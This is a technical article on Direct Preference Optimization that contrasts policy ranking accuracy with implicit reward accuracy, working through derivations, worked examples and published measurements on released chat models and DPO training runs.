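# Preference ranking accuracy of DPO-trained models and their implicit reward

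## What DPO optimises and the two accuracies measured on it

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert dates DPO's wide adoption to autumn 2023, when open chat models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 appeared.

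In theory, a model trained with DPO should separate better answers from worse ones. Researchers have tested this in two ways. The first is to check whether the model gives the better answer a higher probability, which released chat models often fail to do. The second is to compute a reward from the model's probabilities and check whether the better answer gets the higher reward. By this second measure, DPO-trained models do well on their training data, but on unfamiliar answers they usually do worse than a separately trained reward model. The two tests use different quantities and can give opposite results for the same pair of answers, for reasons that follow from the derivation of DPO.

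### Reward modelling and reinforcement learning

DPO trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one that an annotator preferred and one that the annotator rejected. The annotator may be a person or another language model. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and here it means a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

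RLHF usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on good examples of the task. That model writes two answers to each prompt, annotators choose between them, and developers train a reward model on the choices. A reward model maps a prompt and an answer to a single number.

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one goes back to a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

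$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards make the choice a coin flip; a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of preference and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, and DPO depends on that fact.

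Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Training the reward model means making the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

on average over the dataset. In the last stage of RLHF the developers train the policy $\pi$ to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

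$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. The KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the policy, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Because sampling text is not differentiable, the standard way to maximise this objective was reinforcement learning, typically with PPO.

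### From the optimum to a loss

DPO rests on the observation that this objective has an exact solution on paper. Written out, the KL term is itself an average over the policy's answers, so it can go inside the expectation with the reward. Flipping the sign and dividing by $\beta$ then turns the maximisation into

$$\min_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

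This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the thing in the denominator. The denominator fails to be a probability distribution only because its values, summed over all answers, do not come to 1. Call that sum $Z(x)$. Dividing by it repairs the defect, and because $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the policy, the division shifts the objective by a constant. What remains is a genuine KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). So the best policy is

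$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, then normalises. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the reward changes the probabilities. At $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{10}$, about 22,000; at $\beta=1$ it multiplies them by 2.7. But the reference probability remains a factor even in the optimal policy, so if the reference model gives the better answer a much lower probability, the difference in reward has to outweigh that gap before the better answer becomes the more likely one.

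The formula is not much use as it stands, since computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. The trick of the method is to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Every reward function thus has an expression in terms of its own optimal policy. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for both answers in a preference pair, because they share a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, so the term cancels. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum, and write $\hat r(x,y)$ for what is left of the reward, namely $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the answer $y$. Asking again that the observed choices be as probable as possible yields the DPO loss,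 which has the same shape as the loss of the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The DPO loss for each pair depends on four numbers, the log-probabilities of both answers under the trained model and the reference model. Ordinary gradient descent minimises this loss without training a reward model or sampling text.

The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does to a pair:

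$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big).$$

The first factor is a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when $\hat r$ puts the pair in the wrong order and small when it puts the pair in the right order by a wide margin. The second factor raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a baseline that made these changes without the weight degenerated into repeating single words on a summarisation task. The weight depends on $\hat r$, not on the policy's own ordering of the two answers.

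### Explicit and implicit reward

The quantity $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward, which is why the DPO paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Rafailov and colleagues prove that expressing the reward through the policy loses no generality. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, since such functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, each class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The theorem establishes what a policy can represent, but not which policy a finite training run will reach from a finite set of pairs.

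Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that DPO's implicit reward model differs little from the explicit reward model used in ordinary RLHF. Both can start from the same language model, train on the same pairs and minimise the same loss, $-\log\sigma$ of the difference between two rewards, but they differ in how they compute the reward from that model.

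A language model processes text into a hidden representation, a long vector of numbers. To generate text, it multiplies that vector by a matrix and obtains a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An explicit reward model puts a single linear layer in place of that matrix. It takes the vector $h_{x,y}$ that the network produces for the prompt and the complete answer, and its score is the inner product $\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle$ with a learned vector $u$. The implicit reward keeps the token probabilities and adds up one term per token:

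$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})},$$

where $y_k$ is the $k$-th token, $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it and $|y|$ the number of tokens. An implicit reward model can therefore also write answers, and raising an answer's reward means raising its probability. An explicit reward model only scores. It looks like a minor engineering choice, yet Razin and colleagues take as their starting point several earlier findings that implicit rewards tend to generalise worse.

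### One pair, two verdicts

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs for which

$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\ge\;\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

The reference model does not appear in it. (Where a dataset has more than two answers per prompt, they count a success only if the model's whole ordering matches the annotators', which makes the test much harder: with four answers, chance is 1 in 24.) Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs for which

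$$\hat r(x,y_w)\;>\;\hat r(x,y_l).$$

Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success.

The two accuracies can disagree on the same pair of answers, as an invented example shows. Log-probabilities here use natural logarithms and are measured in nats, so a lead of one nat means a probability $e\approx2.72$ times as high. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −100, and DPO with $\beta=0.1$ moves them to −115 and −103.

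| | Reference model | After training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −120 | −115 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Rejected answer | −100 | −103 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Preferred minus rejected | −20 | −12 | +8 | +0.8 |

Training has made the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The implicit reward margin is now +0.8, which counts as correct. The loss on this pair has fallen to 0.37 from 0.69, its value at the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical and the margin is zero. But the policy still gives the rejected answer a log-probability 12 nats higher, which makes it about 160,000 times as probable as the preferred one, so the pair counts as incorrect under ranking accuracy.

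Chen and colleagues regroup the terms of the loss, which makes the discrepancy easy to see. The margin equals $\beta$ times the sum of two log-ratios, one from the policy and one from the reference model. In the example that is $0.1\times(-12+20)=0.8$. The reference model's error of 20 nats enters with a plus sign, so any improvement on it makes the margin positive. To rank the pair correctly, however, the policy must make up all 20 nats, which requires a margin of 2.0. As the margin grows, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.31 at a margin of 0.8 and 0.12 at a margin of 2.0.

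The loss also doesn't determine where the two probabilities end up individually. If training had moved the answers' log-probabilities to −125 and −113, both answers would have become less probable, but the margin and the loss would have been the same. Lambert describes this as a known risk of DPO, since both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls faster.

The policy can also rank a pair correctly when the implicit reward does not. If the reference model starts with the preferred answer at −100 and the rejected one at −120, and training moves them to −104 and −118, the policy still ranks the pair correctly by 14 nats, while the implicit reward has it wrong by 0.6. A correct implicit reward does guarantee a correct policy ranking when the reference model is already right. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model ranks a pair correctly and the DPO loss on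 it is at most 0.6, the policy ranks it correctly too. They concede that the condition is "somewhat moot" because reference models get so many pairs wrong.

Which accuracy matters more depends on the use. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more practical because text comes from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. That seems right, but a log-probability of −115 corresponds to odds of about one in $10^{50}$. Neither answer in the example would ever appear word for word in the model's output, so their relative probability is at best indirect evidence about what the model writes. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study how the training works and decline to recommend it as a measure of model quality. For scoring answers with a DPO-trained model, implicit reward accuracy is the relevant figure.

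### Length

Raw probabilities carry a bias that has nothing to do with quality. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the ones before:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}).$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. None of these exceeds 1, so each added token lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, and long answers are less probable than short ones almost regardless of content. Preferred answers tend to be longer, as Chen and colleagues note, and this lowers ranking accuracy.

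The common remedy is to use the average log-probability per token, which is the total divided by the number of tokens. Suppose that the preferred answer in the example has 100 tokens and the rejected one 80. Under the reference model the averages are −1.20 for the preferred answer and −1.25 for the rejected one, and after training they are −1.15 and −1.29. The policy ranked this pair wrongly by 12 nats on total log-probability, but on the averages both it and the reference model rank the pair correctly. Averaging would not change the ranking of two answers of equal length. On real data, the choice between totals and averages can determine whether a released model's ranking accuracy is somewhat below or somewhat above 50%.

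Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the raw or the length-normalised version is more meaningful. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue for the length-normalised average. They describe it as approximately the quantity that guides generation, and note that it is the usual measure for ranking candidates in beam search (which generates text by keeping several partial answers and extending the best) and in multiple-choice tests. Chen and colleagues are more doubtful, because there is no clear way to sample from length-normalised probabilities. Ordinary token-by-token sampling produces each whole answer with its raw probability, so the raw figure is the literal one for sampled text, and the average corrects for length, an obvious confound. Chen and colleagues report both, which is probably sensible.

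Length matters less for the implicit reward, because a long answer has a low probability under both the policy and the reference model, and much of the effect cancels in the ratio. To test how far this protects the trained policy, Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between average log-probability and answer length on held-out answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.59 for a DPO-trained model. Without a reference model, it was 0.82 when the reward was the plain sum of log-probabilities and 0.34 when that sum was divided by length, which is their own method, SimPO. The reference model in DPO therefore partly corrects for length. The model trained with neither correction produced long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 11.9%, against 15.1% for DPO and 21.5% for SimPO.

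The two accuracies still disagree when log-probabilities are averaged over tokens. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs annotated by GPT-4. In almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, the preferred answer had the lower average log-probability. Averaging had already corrected for length, the most obvious explanation for the disagreement. SimPO avoids this conflict because its reward is the average log-probability multiplied by a constant.

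### What training software reports

The accuracy shown during DPO training is normally the implicit reward accuracy. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page, which documents DPO in the open-source training library TRL, defines "rewards/accuracies" as the proportion of examples in which the chosen answer has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. The DPO guide of Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a training service, likewise describes its "accuracy" as that of the implicit reward model on the preference dataset. The TRL page does not list the policy's ranking accuracy. TRL does log the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, but the number of pairs the policy ranks correctly can't be worked out from these averages. Adding ranking accuracy would take very little work, since the loss already requires both log-probabilities for every pair.

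A high value of the logged metric is weak evidence that the policy itself ranks pairs correctly. If every pair in a dataset were like the one in the table, the software would report 100% accuracy while the policy ranked every pair wrongly. The metric records whether the chosen response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began, which is also what the loss rewards. It doesn't measure whether that change was large enough to correct the ranking.

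Implicit reward accuracy also doesn't measure how much training has changed the policy's preference between the two answers. A sample log in the guide from Thinking Machines, taken 8% of the way through a run, shows an average implicit reward of 0.054 for chosen answers and 0.032 for rejected ones, with the loss at 0.684, barely below its starting value of 0.693. A pair with a gap that small counts as correct, just as a pair with a gap of 5 would. To work out from the implicit rewards how the policy itself ranks the answers, one would also need to know how the reference model ranked them and by how much.

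## Released chat models: measured ranking accuracy against the theoretical ideal

Chen and colleagues tested fourteen open language models on six public preference datasets, counting a pair of answers as correctly ranked when the model gave the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. Most of the preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, despite the common belief that preference training teaches models to do this. Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy a model would have if training had reached the exact optimum of DPO or RLHF, which was close to 100% in most cases. They call the difference between the ideal and measured accuracy the alignment gap. The measured accuracies are reliable, but the ideal ones need more careful interpretation.

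### The models and the data

Four of the fourteen models had gone through preference training. Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tülu-2-DPO-7B were trained with DPO, while Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B IT were trained with RLHF. The other ten stand in for reference models. Seven of them had only been pretrained on raw text (GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia, OLMo, Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma), and three had also been trained on example answers (Vicuna, Tülu 2 and the fine-tuned Zephyr that preceded DPO). The four preference-trained models date from 2023 and early 2024 and have roughly seven billion parameters, so they are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

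The six datasets differ in how the preferred answer was determined. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowd workers chose between two chatbot replies. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the answers. In StackExchange Preferences and Stanford Human Preferences, which draws on Reddit, the better answer is inferred mainly from upvotes. Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise contains pairs of model-written answers. The validation set of AlpacaFarm, a research project on learning from human feedback, is the only one of the six suitable for computing the ideal accuracy, because it has four human votes for each pair.

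Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples per dataset, from the test split where one existed. AlpacaFarm has only about 650 pairs, according to AlpacaEval, the benchmark project that published the votes.

### Chance levels and scores

Guessing ranks a pair of answers correctly 50% of the time. On UltraFeedback, a model has to put four answers in the annotator's order, and guessing succeeds only 4.2% of the time, so a score of 3% is poor but isn't comparable with 3% on pairs. StackExchange questions can also have more than two answers, and the accuracy of guessing depends on the number of answers.

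Results on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm are the easiest to interpret because chance accuracy on both is 50%. The table compares each tuned model with the most closely related model in the survey that had no preference training. This is the fine-tuned model for Zephyr and Tülu, and the pretrained model for Llama 2 Chat and Gemma IT.

| Tuned model | HH-RLHF test, length-normalised | AlpacaFarm, length-normalised | AlpacaFarm, raw |
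|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 49.5% → 50.9% | 54.5% → 54.3% | 41.5% → 42.1% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 51.8% → 51.4% | 53.2% → 53.4% | 41.9% → 42.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 52.1% → 52.0% | 53.0% → 53.4% | 42.1% → 40.2% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 51.9% → 52.5% | 53.6% → 55.6% | 40.4% → 39.1% |

Three of the eight length-normalised scores went down, and the largest gain was 2 points. The standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.6 points with 1,000 pairs and 2 points with 650, so these changes are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. I think the table is the most useful result in the survey because it shows, without relying on theory, that preference training barely changed how often these models ranked unfamiliar pairs correctly.

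Three of the tuned models score unusually high on one dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, reaching 94% or 95% with length normalisation (Gemma IT gets 57%). But its pairs are easy for almost any language model. The pretrained Llama 2 reaches 93.6%, and GPT-2, a model from 2019, reaches 81.5%. The high scores are therefore weak evidence about the effect of preference training.

Both DPO models were trained on pairs drawn from UltraFeedback. Tülu-2-DPO-7B followed Zephyr's recipe, which *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) later reused. With length normalisation, the fine-tuned Zephyr put all four answers in the right order for 2.7% of prompts, and Zephyr-7B-DPO did so for 3.5%. For Tülu 2, the share fell from 2.9% to 2.7% after DPO. Exact ordering is a harsh test, since training on pairs doesn't require a model to learn the full order of four answers. All fourteen models also score below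 chance on this dataset, even after length normalisation. Something other than model quality may therefore be lowering the scores, possibly tied GPT-4 ratings, which a strict ordering may fail to match.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred answers alone, a common step before DPO. This did not significantly raise ranking accuracy, which they find unsurprising because such training gives the model no information about how the preferred answers compare with the rejected ones.

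### Why raw scores fall below 50%

The score of 40%, which is worse than guessing, is more likely due to answer length than to a preference for bad answers. Raw probability is higher for short answers, while human voters tend to prefer long ones. AlpacaEval reports that people chose the longer answer in 64% of the AlpacaFarm votes where the two lengths differed noticeably. Always picking the longest answer agrees with the majority vote in 62.2% of cases, so always picking the shortest would agree in about 38%.

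The surveyed models' raw scores on AlpacaFarm range from 39% to 42%, only slightly better than this rule. GPT-2 scores 40.2%, the same as Llama 2 Chat. If raw probability tracked quality, models so far apart in ability would probably not score the same. On Stanford Human Preferences, the raw scores are lower, at 23% to 24% on the test split for all four tuned models, compared with 42% to 45% with length normalisation.

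Length normalisation removes most of this handicap, and the scores are then slightly above 50% on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm. But always picking the longest answer still scores higher on AlpacaFarm than any length-normalised result in the survey.

### The ideal policy's odds for a pair

How well should a tuned model rank pairs? The reference model still influences the policy at the optimum, so the answer need not be 100%. Dividing the optimal policy's probability for one answer by its probability for the other cancels the constant $Z(x)$ and leaves

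$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;e^{\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)/\beta}.$$

Now let $a$ be the share of all raters who prefer $y_w$. Under the Bradley–Terry model $a=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. Inverting the logistic function gives a reward difference of $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, and substituting this into the ratio gives the formula of Chen and colleagues:

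$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This argument follows the RLHF route, through a reward model that has learned the true rewards. DPO leads to the same place. Write $m$ for the implicit reward margin of a pair. If a share $a$ of the labels favours $y_w$ and the rest favour $y_l$, the average loss on the pair is

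$$-a\log\sigma(m)-(1-a)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-a$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=a$, or equivalently $m=\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. The formula follows because $m$ is $\beta$ times the change in the pair's log-odds since the start of training.

It is easier to use with logarithms:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

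Perfect training shifts the log-probability ratio between the two responses in each pair towards the majority's choice, by an amount that depends only on the vote split and $\beta$. The policy ranks the pair correctly if this shift exceeds any margin by which the reference model favors the other response. Idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that a perfectly trained policy ranks correctly.

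In the invented pair from the previous section, the reference model ranks the two answers wrongly by 20 nats, and $\beta=0.1$. If 75% of raters prefer the better answer, the ideal policy shifts the ranking toward it by $\log 3/\beta\approx11$ nats, which leaves the pair wrongly ranked by 9 nats. If 90% prefer it, the shift is about 22 nats and the pair is correctly ranked by 2. The break-even share is 88%. A policy can therefore satisfy the training objective perfectly and assign the better answer a higher implicit reward, yet still give the worse answer a higher probability.

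A smaller $\beta$ makes the reference model's ordering errors easier to correct. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) prove a condition of the same form in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, for a related family of losses that train on ranked lists of answers. The optimal policy preserves the true order if $\beta\le\Delta/b$ for every neighbouring pair that the reference model misorders, where $b$ is the size of the reference model's error in nats and $\Delta$ is the difference in optimal reward. In the example, where $\Delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, the condition allows $\beta$ up to 0.055 when 75% of raters agree and up to 0.11 when 90% do.

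### The alignment gap on AlpacaFarm

With four votes per pair, a clear majority is either three to one or unanimous. A unanimous vote would put $a$ at 1 and make the optimal odds infinite, so Chen and colleagues set the losing side's share to 0.001 instead of zero. They did not know the $\beta$ behind every released model, so they tried five values. The formula then gives these shifts, in nats:

| $\beta$ | Three votes of four | Four votes of four |
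|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 | 691 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 69 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The shift shrinks for every pair as $\beta$ grows, so the ideal score is lowest at $\beta=10$ and highest at $\beta=0.01$, with the median at $\beta=1$. Chen and colleagues report these results, which exclude evenly split votes. Each ideal score is given as the median, with the range in brackets.

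| Model | Measured, length-normalised | Ideal, length-normalised | Measured, raw | Ideal, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% (86–100%) | 42% | 99% (90–100%) |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 42% | 99% (91–100%) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 40% | 99% (91–100%) |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% (73–97%) | 40% | 93% (67–100%) |

The two DPO models fall short of the median ideal ranking accuracy by 44 points with length normalisation and 57 without. Across all four models, the gap ranges from 19 to 59 points.

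The Gemma row is the least reliable. Its measured scores differ slightly from the 55.6% and 39.1% that Chen and colleagues list in their fuller results, and its length-normalised ideal is the same at $\beta=1$ as at $\beta=10$, although the shifts differ tenfold. The starting point for Llama 2 Chat and Gemma IT is also uncertain, because the survey contains only their pretrained versions, whereas RLHF normally starts from a fine-tuned model.

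### How much of the gap survives scrutiny

The ideal policy has an advantage over the released models because its formula describes a model optimised on these same AlpacaFarm pairs, with the true vote shares as labels, while the released models were trained on other data. People score far below 97% on the same task. AlpacaEval reports that one person's vote matches the majority of the other three voters only 65.7% of the time, and that the best automatic judge in its summary, which uses GPT-4, reaches 69.2%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with ranking accuracy, because Chen and colleagues drop evenly split pairs, but they suggest that a model with no access to the votes would do well to reach about 70%. A length-normalised score of 54% is some 15 points below that level, compared with 44 points below the ideal.

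The vote shares are also rough, because four matching votes don't show that 99.9% of people agree. If 84% of the population preferred an answer, a panel of four would all choose it about half the time. At $\beta=0.1$, a true share of 84% justifies a shift of 17 nats, but the adjusted formula assigns 69. A shift of 17 nats would not correct the 20-nat error in the example.

The length-normalised ideal has a more technical problem. Chen and colleagues put average log-probabilities per token into the formula but leave the vote term unchanged, although that term describes a shift in the log-probability of the whole answer. Suppose the reference model ranks two 100-token answers wrongly by 20 nats in total, or 0.2 nats per token. With a three-to-one vote and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy shifts the difference by about 11 nats and still ranks the answers wrongly by 9. Because the answers are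 equally long, the length-normalised ranking must also be wrong. Yet the calculation sets the full 11-nat shift against the per-token error of 0.2 nats and counts the pair as correct. To be consistent, it would have to divide the shift by the number of tokens too, giving about 0.11 nats per token. The length-normalised ideals therefore overstate what DPO or RLHF would achieve.

The raw ideals use the right quantities but are hard to reconcile with the formula. At $\beta=10$, even a unanimous vote shifts a pair by only 0.7 nats, a factor of two in probability. The fine-tuned Zephyr ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly on raw probability. For the ideal to reach 90%, almost half of all pairs would have to be wrong by less than 0.7 nats across the entire answer, and a single token can easily make a larger difference. In the HH-RLHF examples that Chen and colleagues show, errors range from a fraction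 of a nat to more than 450 nats. The true raw ideal at $\beta=10$ is probably not far above the reference model's score.

The gap of 19 to 59 points is therefore uncertain. At the common setting of $\beta=0.1$, the raw ideal would still be well above 42% if many of the errors are smaller than 69 nats, but calculating it would require the reference model's log-probabilities for each pair. Even so, these models do not rank the AlpacaFarm pairs noticeably better than their predecessors do, as they would if they had learned preferences in a form that carried over to new questions and showed up in their own probabilities. The survey doesn't show whether the training failed on its own data or succeeded there and failed to generalise. Chen and colleagues' own DPO runs, in which the loss falls while most wrong rankings stay wrong, provide direct evidence on that question.

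### Later measurements

Haldar and colleagues repeated the measurement in October 2026 under cleaner conditions. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, had four instruction-tuned models of differing ability write five answers to each (one model wrote two), and ordered the answers with a separate reward model. They kept only prompts where the scores of neighbouring answers clearly differed, which left 1,675 for training and 369 for testing. They trained base models for one epoch at $\beta=0.1$ and ranked the five answers by the policy's average log-probability per token. Because the training and test data came from the same process, the objection about unfamiliar data is much weaker here.

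In tests by Haldar and colleagues, PL-DPO, a version of DPO that trains on the whole ranking at once, improved pairwise accuracy modestly, from 48.6% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 67.9% to 68.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The best of their own methods reached 56.6% and 70.0% on the same two models. After PL-DPO, the smaller model ranked all five answers correctly for 2.4% of prompts and the larger model for 4.4%, compared with 0.8% by chance.

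With ordinary pairwise DPO, the rank correlation between the policy's order and the reward model's rose from −0.04 to 0.04 for the 1.5B model and from 0.44 to 0.45 for the 7B model. Both gains were slightly smaller than those from PL-DPO. The starting model mattered far more than the training, since the 7B model before this training ranked answers much better than the 1.5B model did after any of the methods. This fits the formula, in which the reference model's odds remain a factor even at the optimum.

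Deng and colleagues report higher accuracy for DPO. On UltraFeedback pairs similar to the training data, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B reaches 64.7% and a fine-tuned Mistral 7B reaches 69.7%. The instruction-tuned versions, which were trained on pairs of their own answers, reach 79.2% and 82.2%. If these figures measure the policy's own rankings, DPO models can exceed 60% when the test pairs resemble the training pairs. But it is unclear whether they do, because Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by the policy's probabilities, as Chen and colleagues do, but elsewhere describe it as the accuracy of an implicit reward model, which would make the score depend on the reference model too.

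The four DPO models score closer to the survey on RM-Bench, a test set that varies the style of the answers separately from their correctness, with averages between 53% and 56%. An average just above 50% can hide a strong and consistent preference for style. These models rank about 90% of pairs correctly when the better answer also has the more polished style, but only 13% to 19% when the worse answer does.

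## DPO training runs in which the loss falls and wrong rankings stay wrong

In released models, DPO barely improves rankings on unfamiliar pairs. Chen and colleagues ran DPO themselves and tracked individual training pairs to see whether it corrects the rankings of pairs it trains on. Most of the wrong rankings stayed wrong, even as the loss kept falling.

### The runs and the four groups

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, with three random seeds for each model. They applied ordinary fine-tuning before DPO. They then ran DPO for five epochs (passes over the preference data) on GPT-2 and Pythia, but for only one on Llama 2 because of the computation required. They used half of the test split for validation. For most GPT-2 and Pythia seeds, the validation loss was lowest at the end of the first epoch. It then rose, which is the usual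 sign of overfitting, so someone training a model for use would normally stop after the first epoch.

From the training set they sampled 1,000 pairs and sorted them by two questions: did the reference model rank the pair correctly, and does the policy rank it correctly now? They repeated the sorting as training went on, so a pair could change groups. The definitions alone fix the sign of the implicit reward margin in two of the four groups:

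| Reference model | Policy now | Implicit reward margin | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Either sign | Above or below 0.693 |
| Right | Wrong | Negative | Above 0.693 |
| Wrong | Right | Positive | Below 0.693 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either sign | Above or below 0.693 |

If a policy has turned a right ranking into a wrong one, it must have moved towards the rejected answer, so its loss on that pair must be above the starting value of 0.693. For pairs in the bottom row, the definition does not require the loss to fall.

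The average loss fell and the average margin grew throughout training in every group of pairs except the one where the policy had unlearned a correct ranking. Yet when validation loss was lowest, the policy in the Pythia run that Chen and colleagues show in most detail had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the visible progress was a wider margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy did not improve substantially until far into the overfitting phase.

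Correcting 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs raises overall accuracy only slightly. The pretrained Pythia 2.8B ranks 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly by raw probability. If the fine-tuned version started DPO near that level, correcting a tenth of the remaining pairs would add about 5 percentage points, minus the share of pairs that went from correct to wrong during training.

### How low the loss must go

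Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the exact loss at which a ranking flips. When the reference model's log-probability is $c$ nats higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one, the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on the pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

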